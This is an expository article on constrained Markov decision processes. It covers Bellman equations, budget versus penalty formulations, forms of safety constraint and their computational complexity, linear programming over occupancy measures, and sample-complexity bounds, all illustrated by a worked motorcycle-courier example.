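# Constrained Markov decision processes and the Bellman equations for feasibility and value

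## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of decision-making over time in which the goal is to maximize a reward while keeping one or more costs within set limits. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a reward but no such limits. Operations researchers developed the theory, and communications engineers applied it to networks. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, now use the model for agents that must do a job without too much damage, energy use or delay.

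### States, actions and policies

An MDP describes a system that is in one state s at each time step. A decision-maker picks an action a and collects a reward r(s, a), and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Feinberg and Shwartz explain in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* that such problems are hard because a decision brings an immediate gain or loss and also changes what the system will do later, so the action with the largest immediate profit may be a bad one.

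A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the system's whole history. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic (or randomised) policy draws an action from the probabilities π(a | s). Feinberg and Shwartz warn that authors disagree on whether "stationary" already rules out randomness.

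To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the expected discounted sum, called the value:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value, and a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

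### The Bellman equations

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find a value. Split the sum after its first term: what remains is the same kind of sum, begun one step later from whichever state comes next, and multiplied by γ. For a fixed stationary policy this gives the Bellman equation

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ].

Each state has one such equation and one unknown, and the equations are linear, so school algebra is enough to solve them for a small model.

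The best achievable value V* satisfies a similar equation, with a maximum where the policy's average stood:

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

The best value from s comes from taking the best first action and then continuing optimally. The maximum makes the equations non-linear, so it is no longer obvious that they have a solution or that the solution is unique.

The proof that they do rests on a property called contraction. Write T for the operation that takes any guess V and returns the right-hand side of the equation computed with that guess. Measure the distance between two guesses V and W by their largest gap at any state. Now apply T to both. For a given state and action the reward r(s, a) is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves γ times an average of the gaps at the next states, and an average cannot exceed the largest gap. Taking the maximum over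 actions does no harm either: if every number in a list moves by at most some amount, the largest number in the list moves by at most that amount. Hence

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

Suppose V and W both solved the equation, so that T leaves each unchanged. Their distance D would satisfy D ≤ γD, which requires D = 0 when γ is below 1, so there is at most one solution. A solution exists because, when T is applied repeatedly to any starting guess, each change is at most γ times the one before, so the guesses converge and their limit is the solution. This procedure is called value iteration, and after n rounds its error is at most γⁿ times the error of the first guess. The same argument covers the equation for a fixed policy. It fails at γ = 1, because every distance D satisfies D ≤ D.

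An MDP without constraints does not need a randomised policy, because once V* is known, choosing a maximising action in each state gives a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, describes this policy's optimality as well known for finite models with discounted rewards.

### Adding a budget

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) to the model. Costs accumulate in the same way as rewards, so the cost value V_c obeys the same Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with c in the place of r. Let ρ be the distribution of the starting state, and let V_r(π) and V_c(π) be the reward value and cost value of a policy averaged over ρ. The problem is then

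maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the budget. A model with several costs has a budget for each.

The limit d applies to an expected total, so a policy that meets it may still exceed d on some runs. A designer who cannot accept that needs another kind of constraint, such as one that must hold at every step. The direction of the inequality is a convention. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, require V_c to be at least a threshold because their example is a wireless network that must keep average connectivity above a target while maximising throughput. Multiplying both sides by −1 turns this into an upper limit on −V_c.

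The starting distribution matters in a constrained problem because a policy that stays within the limit from one state may exceed it from another. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore fix the initial state before they define "optimal". Without a limit, the starting distribution hardly matters, since one policy is best from every state.

### Where the model came from

MDPs date from the 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz report that many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's paper on stochastic games as the first study of them, and they credit Ronald Howard's book on policy iteration with starting systematic work on them. For roughly thirty years, most of that work concerned optimality equations like the one for V* above. Those equations require a single objective and usually cannot handle constraints directly.

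Kallenberg traces the start of the constrained theory to chapter 7 of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. Derman showed that a stationary policy suffices in models judged by long-run average reward if every deterministic policy eventually leads the system into a single group of recurring states. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, a short article in *Management Science*, then gave an algorithm that works without that restriction. Later papers cite Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the definition, in which one controller with several objectives minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others.

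Many constrained Markov decision problems came from telecommunications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay, loss and throughput. In some of these networks, the operator guaranteed the bounds by contract as long as the customer's traffic stayed within agreed rates. In a simpler case, a radio transmitter, Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) observe that sending at the highest possible power minimises delay, because more power makes each transmission more likely to succeed. Choosing the power is therefore a decision problem only because average and peak power are limited.

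### Why state a limit instead of a penalty

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract w·c from the reward, for some weight w, and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. The theory of the Bellman equation would then apply unchanged. But w is hard to choose. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, note that the weight has no straightforward relation to the cost the final policy incurs, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

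Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find penalty weights that work. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding an empty energy store 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a fresh agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, every weight satisfied it and many gave good navigation. When they added the lava requirement, two of the 49 runs produced a policy that met both requirements and still navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs succeeded. This is one environment and a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues concede that expert knowledge or a better search method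 would make the tuning somewhat easier. Still, the number of combinations in the grid grows sevenfold with each new requirement.

Fixed weights tend to fail when they are very high or very low. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), agents had to hold a target speed while keeping the penalty low. A fixed weight that was too high biased the agent towards standing still, while one that was too low let it run so fast that it reached the end of the course before time was up.

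Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using limits instead of weights in deep learning generally. They argue that a weight has no meaning on its own because it only balances quantities that may have different units, whereas a limit has the units of the thing it limits, so anyone can check whether a trained system meets it. Limits also help with accountability, because raising one is a visible change to the specification, while lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning.

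They also argue that a penalty can fail to give the right answer, whatever its weight. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty w sin x replaces the limit, every weight w below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which obeys it but makes cos x larger than necessary. At w = 1, the two endpoints tie for the minimum.

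This last argument is weaker for CMDPs. Paternain and colleagues prove that the weighted and constrained problems give the same set of trade-offs when rewards are bounded, stochastic policies are allowed, and some policy stays strictly within the limits. Under these conditions, there is a weight for which the constrained optimum is among the optimal policies of the penalised problem. The practical objection still holds, because the designer does not know that weight in advance.

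Penalties, or several objectives side by side, are sometimes better than limits. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend them where a quantity is a preference and not a requirement. Someone also has to choose the limit d. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experimenters who had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of costs was typical before they could set sensible limits. Roy and colleagues instead set the cost to 1 whenever a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Dividing the cost value by 1/(1 − γ), the total discounted weight of all time steps, then gives the proportion of discounted time in which the behaviour occurs, and most people can say what proportion they would tolerate.

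### A courier with a repair budget

A small example has a cost of this kind. A motorcycle courier is either in normal service (state N) or in repair (state R). The courier chooses between riding slowly and riding fast in N, and has no choice to make in R.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | slow | 1 | 0 | N |
| N | fast | 2 | 0 | R with probability 0.2, otherwise N |
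| R | wait | 0 | 1 | N |

The discount factor is 0.9, the courier starts in N, and the budget is d = 0.9. The discounted weights of all steps add up to 10, so the budget allows repairs to take up at most 9% of discounted time.

The courier has only one real choice, so there are only two deterministic policies. If the courier always rides slowly, the Bellman equation is V_r(N) = 1 + 0.9 V_r(N), which gives a reward value of 10. The motorcycle never needs repair, so the cost value is 0.

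If the courier always rides fast, both states come into play:

V_r(N) = 2 + 0.9 [ 0.8 V_r(N) + 0.2 V_r(R) ]

V_r(R) = 0 + 0.9 V_r(N)

Putting the second line into the first gives V_r(N) = 2 + 0.882 V_r(N), so V_r(N) = 2/0.118 ≈ 16.95. The cost equations have the same shape, with the charge now falling in R:

V_c(N) = 0.9 [ 0.8 V_c(N) + 0.2 V_c(R) ]

V_c(R) = 1 + 0.9 V_c(N)

These reduce to V_c(N) = 0.18 + 0.882 V_c(N), so V_c(N) = 0.18/0.118 ≈ 1.53. Repairs take up about 15% of discounted time, more than the permitted 9%.

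Without a budget, the courier should always ride fast. Riding slowly for one step and fast from then on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 16.95 ≈ 16.25, less than the 16.95 from always riding fast, so "fast" attains the maximum in the optimality equation at N. Value iteration starting from zero would reach the same result, with an error guaranteed to be below 0.01 after 71 rounds. However, this policy exceeds the budget. Whether any policy can meet the budget also depends on the starting state. If the courier started in R, the first step alone would cost 1, so no policy could stay within the budget of 0.9.

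That leaves "always slow" as the only deterministic policy within budget, and it uses none of the 0.9 available. But a CMDP also allows stochastic policies, and Lu and colleagues note that the optimal policy of a constrained problem is in general stochastic. Only a little randomness is needed. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, if any policy satisfies M limits, then some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, the courier needs at most one extra action, and N is the only state with one available. It remains to find how often the courier should ride fast and how much of the gap between 10 and 16.95 can be closed within a budget of 0.9.

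## Choosing the form of the safety constraint

The courier's budget of 0.9 limits only the average over runs, which is reasonable for repair bills but much less reasonable for collisions. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an expected total spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep a safe distance at every step, and a good average distance doesn't help if it hits something once. Stricter constraints guarantee more about each run, but they rule out more policies, which usually reduces the achievable reward, and most make the problem harder to solve.

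### Six kinds of limit

In the table, c_t is the cost at step t, and sums run over all steps from 0 on.

| Form | Condition | What holds on a single run | Methods that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost | E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d | Nothing for certain; one run may cost far more than d | Linear programming if the model is known; Lagrange multipliers if the agent has to learn |
| Long-run average cost | average of E[c_t] over the first T steps, as T grows, ≤ d | Nothing about any finite stretch of time | Linear programming over long-run frequencies |
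| Chance constraint | P(Σ γᵗ c_t > d) ≤ δ | The total stays within d with probability at least 1 − δ; the other runs have no limit | Dynamic programming over state and remaining budget, or a stricter expected-cost limit |
| Cumulative cost on every run | P(Σ γᵗ c_t ≤ d) = 1 | The total never exceeds d | Ordinary MDP methods, with the remaining budget added to the state |
| Peak cost | c_t ≤ d for all t, with probability 1 | No single step costs more than d, but every step may cost d | Recursions with a maximum in place of the sum |
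| Safety at every step | h(s_t) ≤ 0 for all t, with probability 1 | The system never enters an unsafe state | Find the states from which safety can last, then maximise reward among the actions that stay there |

An event that happens only a finite number of times, such as a single disaster, adds nothing to a long-run average, so this form of constraint suits ongoing quantities such as power use or congestion. It also weights all steps equally, while a discounted total gives more weight to early ones. If the courier always rides fast, the motorcycle spends one step in six (about 17%) in repair in the long run, but only 15% of discounted time, because it starts in working order.

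A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds the budget d, but not the size of the excess. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, recommend it for energy systems, transport and finance, where the average cost can be acceptable even when overloads or failures are too frequent. With d = 0 and a cost of 1 for each unsafe state, the constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. According to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this version is hard to handle directly, so most work on it uses approximations or extra assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

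A limit on every run's total suits a resource that can run out. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) give the example of a car driving between two cities, where fuel is the cost, the tank is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. The car cannot burn fuel that it will only buy later, so they require the running total to stay within the budget at every step, not just at the end. They call this an anytime constraint. If no cost is negative, the running total never falls, so limiting the final total is equivalent.

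This form also changes which policies are worth considering. Suppose the courier's discounted repair cost must be at most 0.9 on every run. A stationary policy that ever rides fast can, with bad luck, produce one breakdown after another, so the only stationary policy within the limit is "always slow", worth 10. But the earliest possible repair comes at step 1 and costs exactly 0.9, so the courier can always afford one. Riding fast until the first repair and slowly ever after has a value V that satisfies

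V = 2 + 0.9 [ 0.8 V + 0.2 × 9 ],

where 9 is the value of waiting out the repair and then riding slowly. Hence V ≈ 12.93. The courier only has to remember whether a repair has already happened. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove that stationary policies do not suffice in general for such limits, but that they do once the state includes the remaining budget.

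As the table defines it, a peak-cost limit on states is safety at every step under another name: take h(s) = c(s) − d. The two come apart when someone replaces the hard maximum with something easier to compute. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from the hard limit, because one severe violation can be worse than many small costs, and then work with the recursion

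V(s) = (1 − γ) c(s) + γ max{ c(s), E[V(s′)] }.

The expectation inside the maximum weakens the guarantee when transitions are random. Suppose the present state has a cost of 0, and the next state has a cost of either 2 forever or 0 forever, with equal probability. Then E[V(s′)] = 1 and V(s) = γ, so the policy satisfies a limit of 1 even though half of all runs incur a cost of 2. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also show that methods based on Lagrange multipliers can fail to find the optimum under this constraint.

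The choice also depends on which methods are available. About half of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list are for expected cumulative cost, and the open-source libraries mostly cover that form and the limit on the total cost of every run. Safety during training matters too if the agent has to learn on real equipment. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for cumulative costs usually reach the required safety only at the end of training, whereas those for limits at every step typically aim to be safe during training as well.

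### From a budget to a probability

An expected-cost budget does imply something about the risk of a violation, provided the cost is chosen to count violations. Let c be 1 at each step with a violation and 0 otherwise. Dropping all steps after T can only lower the total, and up to T every discount weight is at least γᵀ. Hence

d ≥ V_c(π) ≥ γᵀ × (expected number of violations up to step T) ≥ γᵀ × P(at least one violation up to step T).

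The last inequality holds because a run with at least one violation adds at least 1 to the count. Dividing by γᵀ gives

P(at least one violation up to step T) ≤ d / γᵀ.

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the bound at T = 100 is 0.01/0.366, or 2.7%. From T = 459 onward, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. At T = 500 it is about 1.5. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over 500 steps, the designer would have to cut the budget d to about 0.000066.

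No sharper bound is possible from γ and d alone. A system whose only risk is a 2.7% chance of one violation at step 100 has a cost value of 0.01, so it uses the whole budget and meets the bound exactly. Discounting gives late violations little weight, so a policy can have a tiny cost value and still be certain to fail eventually. For example, if the courier rides fast on a random 1% of steps in service, the cost value is about 0.018, but the motorcycle eventually breaks down with probability 1.

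For a task of fixed length, the remedy is to drop the discount from the cost. With γ = 1, the bound becomes P(any violation) ≤ d for the whole task, as Wachi and colleagues also derive. This constraint is safe, but it can reject acceptable policies when violations cluster. If 1% of runs have 50 violations each and the rest have none, the expected number of violations is 0.5, while the probability of any violation is 0.01. A budget of d = 0.01 would reject this policy, even though its risk is exactly what the designer meant to allow.

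McMahan and Zhu show that an optimal policy under an expected-cost or chance constraint can exceed an anytime limit by an arbitrary amount. They also show that tightening the budget enough to prevent this can make the resulting policy arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the limit.

### A budget of zero

At d = 0 the bound d/γᵀ is zero for every T, however late. In this one case, a limit on expected cost and safety at every step are the same constraint. The claim is that, for a cost that is never negative and a discount factor above 0,

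V_c(π) ≤ 0 if and only if, with probability 1, c_t = 0 at every step t.

If, with probability 1, no step has any cost, then the expected total cost is zero. Conversely, suppose V_c(π) ≤ 0. The cost value is the sum of the terms γᵗ E[c_t], none of which is negative, so every term must be zero. Each c_t is never negative and has expectation zero, so the probability that it is positive is 0. There are countably many steps, so the probability that at least one has a positive cost is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is 0. Hence, with probability 1, no step has any cost.

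Let c(s) = 1 if h(s) > 0 and c(s) = 0 otherwise. Requiring the expected discounted cost to be at most zero then means that h(s_t) ≤ 0 for all t, with probability 1. The value of γ doesn't matter, because a sum of nonnegative costs with positive weights is zero only if every cost is zero. The size of the cost doesn't matter either, so max{h(s), 0} would work as well. Castellano and colleagues use the undiscounted version to handle positive budgets too. They add the remaining damage budget to the state, count a failure only when that budget drops below zero, and require the expected number of failures to be zero.

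The proof requires nonnegative costs, because a cost of −1 at one step could offset a later violation and leave a total of zero. The equivalence also creates a problem for the usual solution methods. No policy can have a cost below zero, so none satisfies the constraint with a margin, but Paternain and colleagues assume that one does in their result on penalties and limits. Methods built for safety at every step avoid this problem by first finding the feasible states, from which some policy can keep the system safe forever.

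### How hard each problem is to solve

For expected costs, linear programming finds an optimal stochastic policy in time polynomial in the size of the model. Most other combinations of constraint and policy class are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known for them. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) collects the known results. If the policy must be deterministic, a single constraint makes the problem NP-hard, whether it limits the expected cost, the probability of going over budget or the total cost of every run. With two constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. Allowing stochastic policies removes the NP-hardness only for expected-cost constraints.

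The difficulty comes from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu express it as a decision process with one state and two actions. At step i the agent either leaves item i or takes it, receiving its value as reward and its weight as cost. The budget is the weight limit, so a policy that never exceeds it selects a set of items that fits.

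Suppose an agent with a 10 kg limit can choose from one 6 kg item worth 9 and two 5 kg items worth 7 each. The best load that fits is the two 5 kg items, worth 14. If the limit applies to the expected weight, the agent can always take the 6 kg item and add a 5 kg item with probability 0.8. The expected weight is then 10 kg and the expected value 14.6, but 80% of loads weigh 11 kg. Randomising lets the agent take a fraction of an item on average, which makes the problem easy to solve by taking items in order of value per kilogram until the limit is reached. If the limit applies to every run, randomising gains nothing. McMahan and Zhu prove that one can replace each random choice with the most valuable of its possible actions without breaking the limit.

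The knapsack argument applies only when costs have many digits. If costs are coarse, such as 0 or 1 per step, the running total can take few values, so adding it to the state makes the MDP only moderately larger. McMahan and Zhu show that planning under one or more anytime constraints takes polynomial time if the number of digits in the costs grows no faster than the logarithm of the model's size.

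For the hard cases, approximation is often possible. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm for finding deterministic policies under one limit on either expected cost or the cost of every run. The algorithm respects the budget exactly and comes as close as desired to the best reward, in time polynomial in the model's size and the inverse of the error. This settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. The algorithm searches for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a given reward value, so it can round reward values to a coarse grid, which loses a little reward but never breaks the budget. The method does not extend to chance constraints or to several limits at once, where even approximating the best reward is NP-hard if the policy must satisfy the constraints exactly.

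The 2025 result avoids this obstacle by allowing small constraint violations. For any ε > 0, McMahan's algorithm returns a policy with at least the optimal reward that exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a chance constraint, this relaxation can apply to both the cost threshold and the permitted probability. The algorithm was the first to run in polynomial time for chance constraints, for deterministic policies under several expected-cost limits, and for mixtures of different constraint types. It requires costs of moderate size and a fixed number of constraints. If the number of constraints grows with the model, finding even a policy that nearly satisfies them is NP-hard. The algorithm's polynomial running time does not imply that it is practical. With one constraint, the guaranteed running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the sixth power of the number of states.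 For 100 steps and 100 states, the product of these two factors alone is 10²⁶.

Allowing policies with memory can make a problem easier to solve, as allowing randomisation did in the knapsack example. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a limit on expected future cost that must hold again after every history the policy can reach, so low costs earlier cannot offset high costs later. In their example, the system starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and moves to state 3, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 and the other has neither. The limit on future cost is 0 at state 1 and 1 elsewhere. A stationary policy must behave the same way in state 3 whichever state came before, so it can never take the rewarded action. A policy with memory can take that action after state 2 but not after state 1, for an expected reward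 of γ/2. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, but that if small violations are acceptable, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute what a nearly optimal policy with memory would do next after any given history.

These results concern computing time when the model is known. Chance constraints seem less difficult in terms of the amount of data needed to learn a model. Lu and Yi prove that the number of samples needed for near-optimal reward depends on the discount factor and the permitted error in the same way as in an ordinary MDP, with an additional term for certifying the violation probability. Their proof assumes that each action has a bounded number of possible next states and that a planner can solve the constrained problem once the data are collected.

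## Solving a known model by linear programming

Expected-cost limits are the easy case because the problem becomes a linear program: maximise a linear function of some variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The obvious variables, the action probabilities π(a | s), do not work. If the courier rides fast with probability p whenever the motorcycle is in service, the Bellman equations give

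V_r = (1 + p) / (0.1 + 0.018p) and V_c = 0.18p / (0.1 + 0.018p).

Neither is linear in p, because p affects both what the courier does in N and how much time the motorcycle spends there. Both become linear with a different choice of variables.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

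Each time the policy takes action a in state s at step t, it earns r(s, a) with weight γᵗ. Adding up the rewards by state and action instead of by time therefore gives

V_r(π) = Σ_s,a r(s, a) x(s, a) and V_c(π) = Σ_s,a c(s, a) x(s, a).

Both are linear in x. Many papers, including *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021), multiply x by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1 and is a probability distribution. Without that factor, x sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the courier.

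Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The courier, for instance, cannot spend time in repair without having ridden fast. To find the conditions on x, note that the system is in state s at step 0 with probability ρ(s). To be there at a later step t, it must have been in some state s′ one step earlier, taken some action a′ and moved to s:

P(s_t = s) = Σ_s′,a′ P(s | s′, a′) P(s_{t−1} = s′, a_{t−1} = a′).

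Multiply both sides by γᵗ and sum over t = 1, 2, and so on. On the right, one factor of γ comes out in front and the rest of the sum is x(s′, a′). Adding the term for step 0 gives the flow equations, one for each state:

Σ_a x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

The left side is the discounted time spent in s. The right side is the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

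Conversely, every nonnegative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of the policy

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′).

This follows from substituting x(s, a) = m(s) π(a | s), where m(s) is the denominator, into the flow equations. The result is one linear equation per state for m, and the time that π spends in each state satisfies the same equations. They have only one solution, because the difference between two solutions would satisfy the equations without the ρ term, so the sum of its absolute values would be at most γ times itself, and hence zero. If m(s) is zero, the policy never visits s, so its action there doesn't matter. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses a rule fixed in advance for such states.

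The derivation of the flow equations did not assume a stationary policy, so the occupancy measure of a policy with memory also satisfies them. The formula turns that measure into a stationary policy with the same expected reward and cost. Memory therefore gives no advantage under a limit on expected cost, although it helped the courier under a limit on the cost of every run.

### The program and the courier's solution

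The full linear program is

maximise Σ_s,a r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s, a) − γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) = ρ(s) for every state s,

Σ_s,a c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

Each additional budget adds one inequality to the linear program. The program's dual has one variable per state and one Lagrange multiplier per budget.

For the courier, let x_slow, x_fast and x_R be the occupancies of riding slowly, riding fast and waiting in repair. The flow equations for N and R are

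x_slow + x_fast = 1 + 0.9 (x_slow + 0.8 x_fast + x_R)

x_R = 0.9 × 0.2 x_fast = 0.18 x_fast.

The three occupancies sum to 10, so x_slow = 10 − 1.18 x_fast, and the reward x_slow + 2 x_fast equals 10 + 0.82 x_fast. The courier should therefore ride fast as much as the budget allows. The cost is x_R, so the budget requires 0.18 x_fast ≤ 0.9, or x_fast ≤ 5. The solution is

x_slow = 4.1, x_fast = 5, x_R = 0.9,

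with a reward of 14.1 and a cost of exactly 0.9. In N the courier should ride fast with probability 5/9.1, or about 0.55. The only deterministic stationary policy within budget, "always slow", earns 10.

The same approach works for other ways of combining rewards. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses separate occupancies for each step, linked by flow equations between steps. For long-run averages, x(s, a) is the fraction of time spent on the pair (s, a), so γ becomes 1, the ρ term disappears, and the fractions must sum to 1. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* assumes here that every policy leads to a single group of recurring states, which makes the averages independent of the starting state.

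Some limits on risk are also linear in x. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2018) requires the average shortfall of rewards below a level η to be no worse than a benchmark's for every η in an interval, which gives a continuum of constraints. The shortfall at each step depends only on the state and action, so it works like any other cost. Under these constraints, anyone with an increasing, concave utility function, and so averse to risk, would find the policy's rewards at least as good as the benchmark's.

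### Why the best policy may randomise

The nonnegative solutions of the flow equations form a polytope, a flat-sided region whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, so without a budget some deterministic policy is optimal. A budget can cut off part of the polytope and create new corners. The courier's polytope is a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast", and the budget cuts it 59% of the way along. The new endpoint corresponds to the optimal policy, which has to randomise. A budget of 1.53 or more would remove none of the segment, and "always fast" would be optimal again.

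The number of constraints limits how much randomness is necessary. A corner solution of a linear program has at most as many positive variables as the program has equations and inequalities, not counting the conditions x ≥ 0. With S states and M budgets, at most S + M occupancies are therefore positive. Each state that the policy visits has at least one positive occupancy, and the flow equation of a state it never visits reduces to 0 = 0 and drops out of the count. The policy therefore uses at most M actions beyond one per visited state, which is the bound from *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves similarly that, for long-run averages with K constraints, it is never necessary to randomise in more than K states.

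The courier could also randomise once, at the start, committing to ride fast for good with probability 0.59 and to ride slowly otherwise. The occupancies are again 4.1, 5 and 0.9, so the expected reward and cost do not change. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study when one can split a randomised policy into simpler ones in this way in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. The courier cannot use the same probability at each step, because riding fast with probability 0.59 at each step in N would cost 0.96, which is over budget.

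With M constraints, a mixture of M + 1 deterministic policies is enough. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) sharpens this to r + 1 policies for long-run averages in models where every state can reach every other. Here r is the number of linearly independent constraints that hold with equality at the optimum.

The two versions of the courier's policy have identical occupancy measures but different distributions of repairs. If the courier randomises at the start, 41% of runs have no repairs, whereas randomising at every step leads to a repair eventually with probability 1. The occupancy measure x therefore does not determine the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a given amount. If costs are nonnegative, a tight enough limit on expected cost keeps that probability low, but it may also rule out acceptable policies. Expressing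 a chance constraint on that probability exactly requires a state that also records the cost so far.

### Checking that the budget is possible

A useful step before solving the program is to check whether any policy meets the budget. For a single budget d, this means solving an ordinary MDP that minimizes the cost instead of maximizing the reward. The problem is feasible if the minimum cost is at most d.

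The courier's minimum cost from N is 0, achieved by always riding slowly, so a budget of 0.9 is feasible. The first step from R costs 1 and riding slowly afterwards adds nothing, so the minimum from R is 1 and the same budget is infeasible. If the courier starts in R with probability q and in N otherwise, the minimum expected cost is q, and the budget is feasible when q is at most 0.9.

A linear-programming solver would detect infeasibility by itself, but the separate check also measures how much room there is:

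ζ = d − (minimum cost).

Researchers call ζ the Slater constant, after Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint strictly. For the courier, ζ is 0.9 with a start at N and 0.9 − q with a random start. At q = 0.9, the random-start problem is feasible, but no policy satisfies every constraint strictly.

To test whether several budgets can be met together, one can add a variable u, relax every budget dᵢ to dᵢ + u, and minimise u subject to the flow equations. The budgets are jointly feasible if the minimum is zero or less. Checking each budget separately is not enough, because the policy that minimises one cost may exceed the limit on another.

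### When the model comes from a simulator

The linear program requires every transition probability, but a designer often has only a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The natural approach is to draw N samples for each state-action pair, estimate the probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solve the linear program with those estimates.

The optimal policy usually uses the whole budget, so a small estimation error can make it exceed the budget. Suppose the courier estimates the breakdown probability as 0.2 from 400 trial rides, with a standard error of 0.02. If the true probability is 0.22, the policy computed above has a cost of 0.98 instead of 0.9. To stay within the budget even if the probability is 0.24, the courier could ride fast only 46% of the time in N. If the true probability is 0.2 after all, this more cautious policy has a cost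 of 0.76 and earns a reward of 13.47, about 0.63 less than the policy computed above.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples are necessary in general. They assume that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step and that only the transition probabilities are unknown. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may fall short of the optimal reward by ε and exceed the budget by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still fall short by ε in reward but may not exceed the budget at all. With S states and A actions, the total number of samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

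relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²).

The relaxed bound equals the best possible bound for an MDP without constraints, so a constraint requires essentially no extra samples if small violations are acceptable. The algorithm achieves this bound by slightly loosening the budget in the estimated model, so that estimation errors do not exclude the true optimal policy.

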